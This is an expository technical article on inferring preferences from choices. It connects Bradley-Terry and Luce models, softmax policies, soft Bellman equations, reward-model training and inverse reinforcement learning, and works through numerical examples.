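# Inferring preferences from choices under Bradley-Terry and softmax choice models

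## Comparisons, scores, rewards and values

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two options. It gives each option a numerical score, and the chance that someone picks one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Statisticians mostly use the model to estimate the scores from a record of which option won each comparison. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields of application. Chess ratings use a closely related model, and AI developers use Bradley-Terry to turn people's judgments of chatbot answers into a training signal.

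A second line of work studies sequences of decisions. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers in this field often describe a decision-maker by a softmax policy, which picks higher-value actions more often but still sometimes picks the others. They can also infer rewards from observed behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. For a single decision, both lines of work use the same formula, but the numbers in it may measure different things. Most of the difficulty in inferring preferences from choices comes from this difference.

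### The Bradley-Terry model

In its ratio form the model gives every option i a positive strength w_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

An option with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons in four. Writing u_i = log w_i for the score of option i turns this into the logistic form,

P(i over j) = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j)) = σ(u_i − u_j),

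where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0.

If two options have scores of 2 and 1, their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, so the first wins with probability 7.39/10.11, or 0.731. Adding 10 to both scores leaves this probability unchanged because the difference is still 1. Analysts therefore can't determine the zero of the scale from comparisons, however many they have, and fix it by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the two common conventions, which are to make all scores sum to zero or to set the score of one reference option to zero. Score differences are meaningful because each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.72.

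*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects some two dozen reasons to use this formula rather than another S-shaped curve. One of the simplest, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, is that odds should multiply along a chain. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, then A's odds against C should be 6 to 1, a probability of 0.857. Requiring this of every three options leads to the Bradley-Terry model. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of the logistic function and gives a probability of 0.865 in the same example. Hamilton and colleagues note that fits of the two models are usually very similar, so the choice seldom matters much in practice.

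Giving each option a single score is a much stronger assumption. Ten options make 45 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own probability, but the model describes all 45 with nine free parameters.

### Fitting scores to choices

The standard way to find the scores is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Each comparison contributes log σ(u_winner − u_loser), and the fit maximises the sum of these terms. If one option beats another in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, which reproduces the observed 73 per cent.

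With more options there is no such shortcut, but the solution has a simple property. Let n_ij be the number of times i met j. Setting the slope of the summed log-probabilities to zero gives, for every option i,

wins of i = Σ_j n_ij σ(u_i − u_j).

The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for i against the opponents it met, so at the best fit every option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. It also follows that once the schedule of comparisons is known, the win totals contain all the information in the data about the scores, so it doesn't matter which opponents an option beat.

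This procedure is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression models the probability of a yes as σ of a weighted sum of inputs. For a comparison of i with j, the input for i is +1, the input for j is −1, all other inputs are 0, and there is no constant term. The weighted sum is then u_i − u_j, and the regression weights are the scores. Any statistics package can do the fit.

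An option that has won every comparison has no finite best score, because raising its score always makes the record a little more probable. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition for the scores to be well determined, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957: for every split of the options into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. When the data don't meet this condition, analysts add a penalty on large scores or a prior distribution over them, and the estimated scores then depend partly on the penalty or prior.

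### Several options, and temperature

The Luce choice rule extends the model to a menu of any size. The probability of choosing option i from a menu S is

P(i from S) = exp(u_i) / Σ_{k in S} exp(u_k).

Adding a third option with score 0 to the earlier pair gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Both of the original options become less likely, but the ratio between their probabilities is still 2.72 to 1. In these models, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

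The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from essentially this property. His axiom requires that the probability of choosing i from a smaller menu equal its probability in the full menu divided by the total full-menu probability of the smaller menu's members. The full-menu probabilities can then serve as strengths, and the formula holds for every menu. With two options, it is the Bradley-Terry model. People sometimes violate the axiom, most plainly when an option added to the menu closely resembles one already there.

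Under the name softmax, the same rule is standard in neuroscience and cognitive psychology, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, point out. Users of the softmax form usually write each score as a value v divided by a temperature τ, a positive number that sets how random the choices are:

P(i from S) = exp(v_i/τ) / Σ_{k in S} exp(v_k/τ).

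With only two options, dividing top and bottom by exp(v_1/τ) leaves

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v_1 − v_2)/τ)) = σ((v_1 − v_2)/τ).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores v/τ. For values of 2 and 1, the better option is chosen with probability 0.525 at τ = 10, 0.731 at τ = 1 and 0.881 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the worse option is chosen only about once in 22,000 times. Values of 4 and 2 at τ = 2 give the same choice probabilities as values of 2 and 1 at τ = 1. A fit therefore returns values in units of the temperature, and recovering the values themselves requires knowing τ from another source.

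### States, actions and values

Unlike the choices discussed so far, choices in reinforcement learning have consequences for later choices, and describing them takes a few more terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the basic ones with a household thermostat. The state s is the current room temperature. The action a is to turn the heater on or off. The reward r(s,a) is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and here it is a fixed rule that turns the heater on below 70°F and off at 70°F or above. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count than immediate ones. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

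Three further quantities summarise the future. The action value Q(s,a) is the discounted total of rewards from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. The advantage A(s,a) is the difference between the two. Writing s′ for the next state and E for an average over what it might be,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]
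V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a)
A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the room warms by two degrees per step with the heater on and cools by two degrees per step with it off. Under the rule, a room at 68°F alternates between 68 and 70 and the reward is 1 at every step, so V(68) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At 66°F the room is too cold, so the current reward is 0 whether the heater is on or off. Turning it on brings the room to 68 one step later, so Q is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Turning it off lets the room fall to 64, and the room then takes two more steps under the rule to reach 68, so Q is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Since the rule always turns the heater on at 66, V(66) is also 9.

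| Action at 66°F | Reward now | Action value Q | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0 | 9.00 | 0 |
| Heater off | 0 | 7.29 | −1.71 |

A softmax policy would replace the fixed rule with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). This also changes the values a little, because a chooser who will sometimes err later can expect different future rewards. Soft values are the versions of Q and V for such a chooser.

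### Reward models and preference data

In the thermostat example, someone wrote the reward by hand. Developers of language models learn a reward from comparisons instead, because nobody can write a formula for how good an answer to an arbitrary question is. A typical record in a preference dataset contains a prompt x, two responses, and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The record need not include how much better the chosen response was or why the judge preferred it.

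A separate score for each response would be of little use here, since most responses turn up in only one or two comparisons and the developer wants to score new ones. The remedy is to fit a function. A reward model r(x,y) takes a prompt and a response y and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model, with a small extra layer on top that produces the number, and then adjust the whole network to lower the average of

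−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

This is the earlier maximum-likelihood fit with r(x,y) in place of u. If the model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss; if the scores are swapped, it adds 1.31. Fang and colleagues observe that because all prompts and responses share one function, it can predict preferences between responses that no person has compared.

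The term "reward model" comes from the next stage of training, where the function's output serves as the reward in a reinforcement-learning problem. In the usual set-up, as Lambert describes it, the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. The episode then ends, so there is no later state whose value might count.

### Origins

The mathematics is much older than this use of it. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone sought to explain why one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He assigned each item a position on a psychological scale and let the perceived position fluctuate around it, which led him to the bell-curve model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version soon afterwards for chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce published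 his axiom in 1959. The economist Daniel McFadden (1972) gave the many-option formula an economic foundation in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper that appeared in a book two years later. The Nobel Prize (2000) background paper on his work contrasts his account with that of the psychologists, who took choice itself to be random. In McFadden's account, each person picks what is best for them, and the randomness represents tastes and circumstances that the analyst cannot see. If those hidden terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the Luce rule follows exactly.

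Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco area, McFadden's team surveyed travellers and used the model to forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2. McFadden later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that his team's forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using buses, and the errors happened to offset each other. A model can therefore predict the total of people's choices accurately even when its estimates of what they value are wrong.

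### When a score is a reward

Thurstone wrote that any comparison first requires specifying what the judge is comparing, such as weight or excellence. The formulas above convert choices into differences of some quantity without specifying which quantity. A score fitted to choices is therefore a reward only if the chooser was comparing rewards.

The cold room shows how much these interpretations can differ. Suppose that a person takes over the switch for one step at 66°F, after which the thermostat resumes its rule, and that the person chooses by softmax with τ = 1. Someone who compares action values turns the heater on with probability σ(1.71) = 0.847. Someone who compares only the rewards one step later, which are 1 with the heater on and 0 with it off, does so with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Someone who compares the rewards of the current step, which are both 0, does so with probability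 0.5. With enough records of any one of these people, a researcher could fit the Bradley-Terry model to them perfectly and would find a score difference of 1.71, 1 or 0, respectively. The true difference in r(s,a) between the two actions is 0, so the fit recovers it only for the person who compares current rewards.

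## Why a softmax policy is a Bradley-Terry model of soft values

A model can fit someone's choices perfectly without identifying what they were comparing. The definition of a softmax policy narrows this down by putting action values in the exponent, but it doesn't specify which action values. Someone who chooses partly at random today will also do so tomorrow, so a forecast of the future has to account for that randomness. Economists worked out one way to do this in the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers reached the same equations about two decades later from a different starting point.

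Both groups faced the same obstacle. Ties aside, the best policy in an ordinary decision problem always picks the same action in a given state. But Rawat and Rust (2026), in their survey of the two literatures, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people in the same recorded state typically do different things, which a model with a deterministic policy can't explain. The model therefore needs a source of randomness in the choices, at least from the observer's point of view.

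### Shocks that only the agent sees

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to put a rebuilt engine in each bus. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) modelled him as minimising long-run costs. The data included each bus's mileage since its last engine replacement, but Zurcher presumably knew more about a bus than its mileage. The working paper that sets out the theory, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* (Rust, 1985), adds a term ε(a) to the utility of each action a, which the agent sees before choosing but the statistician never sees. These shocks are McFadden's hidden terms, with new ones drawn each period.

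The derivation needs three assumptions:

- The agent's payoff in a period is the sum r(s,a) + ε(a).
- The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ and mean zero.
- Once the state and the action are fixed, today's shocks carry no information about tomorrow's state or tomorrow's shocks.

Let V(s) be the average value of being in state s, before the agent has seen its shocks there. On seeing them, the agent picks the action with the largest

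r(s,a) + ε(a) + γ E[V(s′)].

The third assumption keeps the last term free of today's shocks. The parts other than the shock can then go into one number,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

and the agent picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). This is McFadden's one-off choice with Q in place of the immediate utility.

To get the probabilities, write w_a = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) and W for the sum of w_a over all actions. A property of the Gumbel distribution is that the total Q(s,a) + ε(a) stays below a level x with probability exp(−c w_a exp(−x/τ)), where the constant c, about 0.561, makes the mean of the shock zero. The shocks are independent, so the probability that every total stays below x is the product of these terms, and multiplying them adds up the w_a:

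P(best total below x) = exp(−c W exp(−x/τ)).

A single action with value τ log W would have exactly this distribution. The average of the best total is therefore

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

Action a wins at level x if its own total lands there and all the others fall below. The probability density of that event is (c w_a/τ) exp(−x/τ) exp(−c W exp(−x/τ)), in which only the factor w_a depends on the action. At every level, then, the winner is a with probability w_a/W, and

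π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ).

This is the softmax policy. The calculation also shows that the chosen action's total averages V(s), whichever action is chosen. The average shock to an action when the agent takes it is therefore V(s) − Q(s,a), which equals −τ log π(a|s). When the agent takes an action it rarely takes, the shock favouring that action was probably large.

Rawat and Rust call the assumptions of Gumbel shocks and independence over time restrictive, and explain that economists adopted them largely to keep computation manageable. Normally distributed shocks would not give closed formulas. Independence would fail in Zurcher's case if, for example, a bus had a lasting fault that he knew about but the records omitted.

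### A bonus for entropy

The machine-learning derivation has no hidden shocks. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s).

Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and log 2, or 0.693, when two actions are equally likely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) train simulated swimming and walking robots to maximise the expected sum of

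r(s,a) + τ H(π)

over all the states they visit, with later terms discounted. (They write α for the weight τ.) The aim is for the robot to learn all the good ways of doing a task instead of settling on one, which helps it explore and gives a better starting point for learning related skills.

Let V(s) now be the best achievable total from state s, bonuses included, and define Q(s,a) from it as before. In a single state the agent has to choose probabilities q_a that sum to one and maximise

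Σ_a q_a Q(s,a) − τ Σ_a q_a log q_a.

Raising q_a slightly changes the objective at the rate Q(s,a) − τ log q_a − τ. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So Q(s,a) − τ log q_a equals some constant C for all actions, which means q_a = exp((Q(s,a) − C)/τ). The probabilities must sum to one, so C = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ), and the policy is again softmax. The maximised objective is the average of Q(s,a) − τ log q_a, which equals C because every term does. So V(s) = C, which is the same formula for V as before.

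Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had earlier used entropy for a different purpose, to predict what a decision-maker will do from certain averages of its past behaviour. Among the many policies that reproduce those averages, they choose the one with the greatest entropy because it assumes the least beyond the data. They prove that this choice gives the best worst-case guarantee when predictions are scored by the log-probability they assign to what happens. The solution is a softmax policy with the same recursion, at τ = 1 and without discounting, and the weights that enforce the match with the data act as the reward.

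The word "causal" in their title means that the method measures each action's randomness given only what the decision-maker has seen so far. A 2008 version maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. Rawat and Rust explain that this also counted the environment's randomness, so the model was biased towards risky actions when the environment was uncertain.

### The soft Bellman equation

Putting the formula for V into the definition of Q gives one equation for both models:

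Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s′,b)/τ)].

This is the soft Bellman equation. It has the log of a sum where the ordinary Bellman equation has the largest Q(s′,b). With n actions, the log-sum term exceeds the largest Q(s′,b) by at most τ log n, so the soft equation approaches the ordinary one as τ goes to zero.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the equivalence as a theorem. If both models have the same states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor, the shocks have mean zero and scale 1, and entropy has weight 1, then the two models have the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observable histories. Both derivations end in the soft Bellman equation, so we need only show that this equation has a single solution. If the largest gap between two solutions were d, their log-sums would differ by at most d, and discounting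 would reduce this to at most γd on the left-hand side. Then d ≤ γd, which for γ < 1 is possible only if d = 0. Rawat and Rust give the result for any τ, provided that the scale of the shocks equals the weight on entropy.

The average shock helps explain the agreement. When an agent takes action a, the shock it receives is −τ log π(a|s) on average. Averaging over the actions gives −τ Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is τH(π). The entropy bonus therefore equals the average gain that the agent that receives shocks gets from seeing them before it chooses.

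Setting the mean of the shocks to zero is usually harmless. A standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.577, but Kang shows that a mean of μ only adds γμ/(1 − γ) to every Q, which doesn't change the policy. This holds because Kang's decision problems never end, so the extra μ's add the same amount to the value of every course of action. If some actions end the problem early, the mean of the shocks affects choices.

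### The log-odds between two actions

Take any two actions a and b in one state and divide their probabilities. They have the same normalising sum, which cancels:

π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

log[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/τ.

Among the occasions when the agent takes either a or b, it takes a with probability

σ((Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))/τ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores Q(s,a)/τ. If the state has only two actions, the formula gives the entire policy. With more actions, the policy is the Luce choice rule, and the formula holds for every pair.

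Rawat and Rust also write the policy as τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where the right-hand side is the soft advantage. Since V(s) is the same for every action in a state, the advantages of two actions differ by the same amount as their action values, so either can be used as scores.

Substituting the definition of Q shows what a score difference contains:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ(E[V(s′) after a] − E[V(s′) after b]).

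It equals the difference in rewards if γ is zero or both actions lead to equally valuable futures. Otherwise, an action's score also includes the value of the future it leads to.

### Two states worked through

Suppose γ and τ are both 1. In state A, "left" gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B, while "right" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In B, "up" gives a reward of 2 and "down" gives 0, and both end the episode.

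The calculation runs backwards from B. Nothing follows the actions there, so their soft values are their rewards, 2 and 0, and the agent goes up with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The soft value of B is

V(B) = ln(e² + e⁰) = ln 8.389 = 2.127.

In A, left has soft value 0 + 2.127 and right has soft value 1. The agent goes left with probability σ(1.127) = 0.755.

An analyst who fitted the Bradley-Terry model to many choices in A would find that left scores 1.127 higher than right. Interpreting this as the difference in immediate rewards would be wrong, because left's immediate reward is actually 1 point lower. The model fits the choices perfectly, and the whole error of 2.127 is V(B), the value of the state that left leads to. In B, the same interpretation would be correct, because nothing comes after the choice.

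The soft value of B is higher than any reward available there. Going up with probability 0.881 earns 1.762 on average, and the other 0.365 of the soft value is the entropy of the choice in B or, if the randomness is explained by shocks, the average gain from those shocks. An agent that forecasts what happens in B differently will choose differently in A, even if it still applies the softmax formula in both states.

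| Value the agent puts on reaching B | V(B) | Probability of left in A |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward available in B | 2.000 | 0.731 |
| Average reward from softmax choices in B | 1.762 | 0.682 |
| Soft value of B | 2.127 | 0.755 |

The top row describes an agent that plans as if it will choose perfectly from now on. Rawat and Rust attribute this assumption to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), an early method that puts ordinary action values into the softmax formula and so treats randomness as error. Haarnoja and colleagues draw a related contrast with Boltzmann exploration, an older technique that randomises in the current state but does not plan to reach states where more randomness will be possible. The Bradley-Terry model describes the choice in A in all three rows, but its scores are soft values only in the last row.

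In the example, going left then up earns 2 in total and has probability 0.755 × 0.881 = 0.665. Going right earns 1 and has probability 0.245, and going left then down earns 0 and has probability 0.090. The Luce rule gave the same probabilities earlier for a menu of three options with scores 2, 1 and 0. Whenever actions have deterministic outcomes and γ is 1, choosing step by step with soft values is equivalent to making a single Luce choice among complete paths.

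If up and down both had a reward of 1, every path would have a total reward of 1, yet the agent would go left two times in three, because two of the three paths start that way. If B had a third action with a reward of 1, V(B) would rise to 2.408 and the odds of left against right would go from 3.09 to 4.09. The independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds for the actions available in A, but adding an action at a later state can change the odds between them.

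The mean of the shocks also affects the choice, because going left adds one more round of shocks than going right. With uncentred shocks of mean 0.577, the agent would go left with probability 0.846.

### Where the randomness comes from

In B the agent goes down about 12 times in 100, which reduces its reward by 2 points each time. The models describe those occasions differently.

If hidden shocks drive the choice, going down was the right decision every time the agent did it. Something the analyst didn't record made down better by more than 2 points, and forcing the agent to go up would have made it worse off. The weak part of this account is the assumed distribution of the shocks. Only the extreme-value family, which includes the Gumbel distribution, leads to the softmax formula, and nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why hidden influences should follow it, as Matějka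 and McKay (2015) complain in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*.

If the agent has a taste for entropy, it goes down despite knowing that down is worse, because it values mixing its actions. This makes sense for a robot whose designers wrote the entropy bonus into its objective. It is harder to believe of people, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Ziebart and colleagues' derivation avoids this problem because it uses entropy to describe the forecaster's caution, without assuming that the agent has a taste for entropy.

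Matějka and McKay propose a third explanation, in which the agent makes mistakes. It doesn't know the payoffs beforehand and can study them, but study is costly. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. They motivate this with someone who finds things out by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, since the expected number of questions needed is proportional to the same quantity. The agent decides what to find out and how precisely, and then takes the action that looks best. When the true payoffs are v_1, v_2 and so on, the best strategy takes action i with probability

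p_i exp(v_i/λ) / Σ_j p_j exp(v_j/λ).

Here p_i is the average probability that the agent takes action i across all the situations it considers possible. If the actions look alike beforehand, all the p_i are equal and cancel, which leaves the softmax formula with λ as the temperature. In this model, an agent that goes down in B has misjudged the payoffs because examining them more closely wasn't worth the effort. Telling it which action has payoff 2 would help it.

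When the actions don't look alike beforehand, the log-odds are

(v_i − v_j)/λ + log(p_i/p_j),

and the Bradley-Terry score mixes payoff with expectation. Suppose that someone goes to a familiar restaurant four times as often as to a new one. On an evening when the two happen to be equally good, this person still picks the familiar one with probability 0.8. An analyst who took scores for payoffs would credit it with a lead of log 4, or 1.386, all of which comes from what the person believed before looking.

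### Why choices alone cannot separate the explanations

In B, the agent chooses up 88 per cent of the time and down 12 per cent, and all the explanations predict this. Kang's theorem shows that hidden shocks and a taste for entropy predict the same choice probabilities for every set of states, actions and rewards, so watching the agent in new situations won't tell them apart. A record of what the agent saw would help. The hidden-shock model implies that an analyst could predict Zurcher's decisions from his private information about each bus, whereas an agent with a taste for entropy would stay random however much the analyst knew.

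Hidden shocks and costly information can produce the same choice probabilities in many models besides softmax. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, allow the shocks to follow almost any distribution, including ones in which similar options get similar shocks. For each such model they construct a cost of information that yields the same choice probabilities, and they prove the converse for every cost in the class they define. An analyst who found that the softmax formula fits badly therefore could not tell from that alone which explanation is right.

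The two explanations make different predictions when the menu changes. Suppose a traveller takes the bus half the time and the train half the time, and the company adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. With independent shocks and equal scores, the two buses together now get two thirds of the trips. Matějka and McKay's agent knows that the buses are duplicates, ignores one of them, and still takes a bus half the time. They also show that adding an option can make an existing one more popular, because the new option may make it worth gathering information that happens to favour the old one. No model with hidden shocks can produce this. The result is consistent with the equivalence that Fosgerau and colleagues proved, because that equivalence matches the models for one menu and one set of prior beliefs, and a new menu changes the p_i and therefore the scores.

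Matějka and McKay's agent makes only one choice. Rawat and Rust point out that when an agent learns over a sequence of choices, the state must include its current beliefs. *Costly Attention and Retirement* (2019) uses a 2017 result by Steiner and colleagues that a wide class of these sequential models also has softmax-like solutions. But the value of reaching a state can differ from its value in the other models. Suppose that λ is 1 and the agent arrives in B knowing that one action has reward 2 and the other 0, with no idea which. It chooses the better action with probability 0.881, as before, and gets an average reward of 1.762. Subtracting the information cost of 0.328 gives a value of 1.434 for reaching B. The other models instead added 0.365 to the average reward, which gave 2.127, so the difference is exactly log 2.

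An analyst who knew the rewards could use this difference to tell the models apart. Otherwise, the analyst could explain the same choices in A by shocks and a reward of 0 for left, or by costly information and a reward of 0.693 for left, if left and right also looked alike to the agent beforehand. The inferred reward therefore depends on which explanation of the randomness the analyst assumes.

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, work out what more an analyst would need for one-off choices in a model with both hidden shocks and costly information. If the data include enough separate variation in what affects the payoffs, the agent's beliefs and the cost of information, the analyst can recover how each depends on what the data record, even without knowing the agent's prior beliefs. The beliefs themselves are harder to recover.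 The analyst can recover them if there are no hidden differences between people, but otherwise has to assume that people's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

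## Choices in different states as comparisons in different contexts

A record of real decisions usually covers many states. Harold Zurcher, for example, decided whether to replace engines at many mileages. Within each state, a softmax policy is a Luce model of the available actions, so the record can be modeled as a collection of Luce models, one for each state. The comparisons are contextual, meaning that the scores depend on the situation in which the agent chooses, here the state.

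Let n(s,a) be the number of times the agent took action a in state s, let n(s) be the total number of choices there, and write u(s,a) for the score Q(s,a)/τ. The log-likelihood of the record is

Σ_s { Σ_a n(s,a) u(s,a) − n(s) log Σ_b exp(u(s,b)) }.

The terms inside the braces involve only one state and are the log-likelihood of a Luce model for that state's menu. Rawat and Rust call the sum the partial likelihood. The full likelihood also includes the probability of each observed move from one state to the next, but those factors provide no information about the reward if the analyst already knows how the environment behaves.

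### Offsets between states

In the two-state example, an unlimited record shows that left scores 1.127 more than right in A, and that up scores 2 more than down in B. The agent never chooses between left in A and up in B, because it is never in both states at once. With left at 1.127 and right at 0, scores of 2 for up and 0 for down fit the record perfectly, and so do scores of 102 and 100.

Adding any amount c(s), called the context offset, to all the scores in state s leaves every choice probability unchanged. A Bradley-Terry model of one set of options has a single arbitrary constant, but here each state has its own. With 100 states and three actions in each, there are 300 scores, and the choices determine only 200 independent differences between them.

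*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the one-state case as a graph in which each action is a point and a line joins any two actions that someone has compared. If the graph is connected, the comparisons determine all the scores up to one constant. Choices from several states produce a graph in separate pieces, and each piece has its own constant.

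An analyst could relate scores in different states by asking direct questions, such as whether someone would rather go up in B or left in A. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend to such comparisons. Records of ordinary behaviour don't contain them, so an analyst who has only those records must assume something about the scores or about the agent's foresight.

### Shared features

One such assumption is that the same function gives the scores in every state. In the simplest version, the analyst measures a list of features φ(s,a) for each state and action and takes the score to be a weighted sum θ·φ(s,a), with the same weights θ everywhere. The agent then prefers a to b in state s with probability

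σ(θ·(φ(s,a) − φ(s,b))).

Suppose a commuter's score for a route depends on its length in minutes and on whether it is raining. On dry mornings, the log-odds of choosing a 20-minute route over a 30-minute one are 1, so each minute has a weight of −0.1. The analyst can then predict log-odds of 2 for a 25-minute route over a 45-minute one on a wet morning. But rain is the same for every route on a given morning, so it cancels from every difference in scores, and the analyst cannot estimate its weight from any number of mornings. Shared weights let the analyst use choices in one state to predict choices in another only through features that differ between the options within a state.

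The link also depends on the function being right. If the commuter minds each extra minute more in the rain, the prediction for wet mornings will be wrong. The analyst can at least check this, because the commuter also makes choices on wet mornings.

Even with the right function, some feature differences may be rare in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which the maximum-likelihood weights converge in the directions that the data cover well, but an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the analyst collects. This happens because actions that rarely appear in the data can score much too high by chance, and the agent then picks them. When the researchers scored actions pessimistically, by allowing for the uncertainty in the weights, the loss shrank roughly as one over the square root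 of the number of comparisons.

### The soft Bellman equation as a link

Because the agent looks ahead, its choices in A also carry information about the value of being in B. Suppose the agent receives an extra reward w in B whether it goes up or down. This reward cancels when the agent compares up with down, so it doesn't affect choices in B. But left leads to B, so w raises the soft value of left by γw and the log-odds of left against right by γw/τ.

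An extra reward of γw for going left would have the same effect on the choices in A. The analyst therefore needs to know something about the rewards, in addition to the transitions, the discount factor and the temperature. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this action an anchor action.

Suppose the analyst knows that down earns 0 and right earns 1, with γ and τ both 1. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the value of each state follows from how often the agent takes the anchor action:

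V(B) = 0 − log 0.1192 = 2.127
V(A) = 1 − log 0.2447 = 2.408.

The soft value of left is V(A) + log 0.7553 = 2.127. This equals V(B), so the immediate reward for going left is 0, which is correct. If the analyst assumed the wrong reward for an anchor action, the inferred rewards would also be wrong, but the model would fit the choices just as well. If there are no anchors, potential shaping changes the rewards in many states without changing any choices.

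Rawat and Rust describe Hotz and Miller's 1993 method, which uses both links. The analyst first estimates the choice probabilities from how often people took each action. For every state and action, the analyst then computes the expected discounted total of each feature from that point on. If the reward is θ·φ(s,a), the soft value is θ times these totals plus a term for future shocks, which the estimated probabilities determine. Fitting θ is then a Luce regression on expected future features. The feature "being in B" is the same for both actions in B, but its expected total differs between left and right in A, so its weight no longer cancels from every comparison.

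### Free choices, questions and whole trajectories

The menu behind a comparison depends on how the analyst obtained it.

| Data | Options in the comparison | Score of an option |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice in a state | The chosen action and every available alternative | Action value |
| Two-option question in a state | The two actions in the question | Whatever the person compares |
| Choice of a whole trajectory | Every path from the starting state | Total reward along the path |

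A free choice shows which action the agent took, but the analyst has to work out which alternatives it rejected. A two-option question states both options. Questions can also provide evidence about actions that people seldom take. If three actions have scores of 7, 1 and 0, the agent takes one of the two worse actions only about three times in 1,000 free choices, so the record contains little evidence about which of them it prefers. Every question that asks the agent to choose between those two actions provides a direct comparison.

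Zhu and colleagues show that two common forms of inverse reinforcement learning fit this scheme. In the action-based form, each observed action is the winner of a Luce choice among all the actions in its state, with action values as scores. In the trajectory-based form, which corresponds to Ziebart's maximum-entropy method of 2008, the person's path is the winner of a Luce choice among all paths from the same start. A path's score is its total reward, and Zhu and colleagues assume deterministic transitions. Both forms use maximum likelihood, as reward models do, but they learn from observed behavior rather than from answers to questions.

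With four actions and ten steps, the trajectory menu contains 4¹⁰ paths, more than a million. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error. This bound grows with the number of paths in the trajectory-based form and with the number of actions in the action-based form.

The two forms can also give different choice probabilities for the same agent. In the action-based form, Zhu and colleagues use ordinary action values, which assume that the agent will act optimally later. In the version of the two-state example where every path has a total reward of 1, a softmax over paths gives each path a probability of one third. With ordinary action values, left and right have equal scores, so the agent goes right half the time and takes each path through B a quarter of the time. Rawat and Rust call this shift of probability towards paths with fewer branches "label bias".

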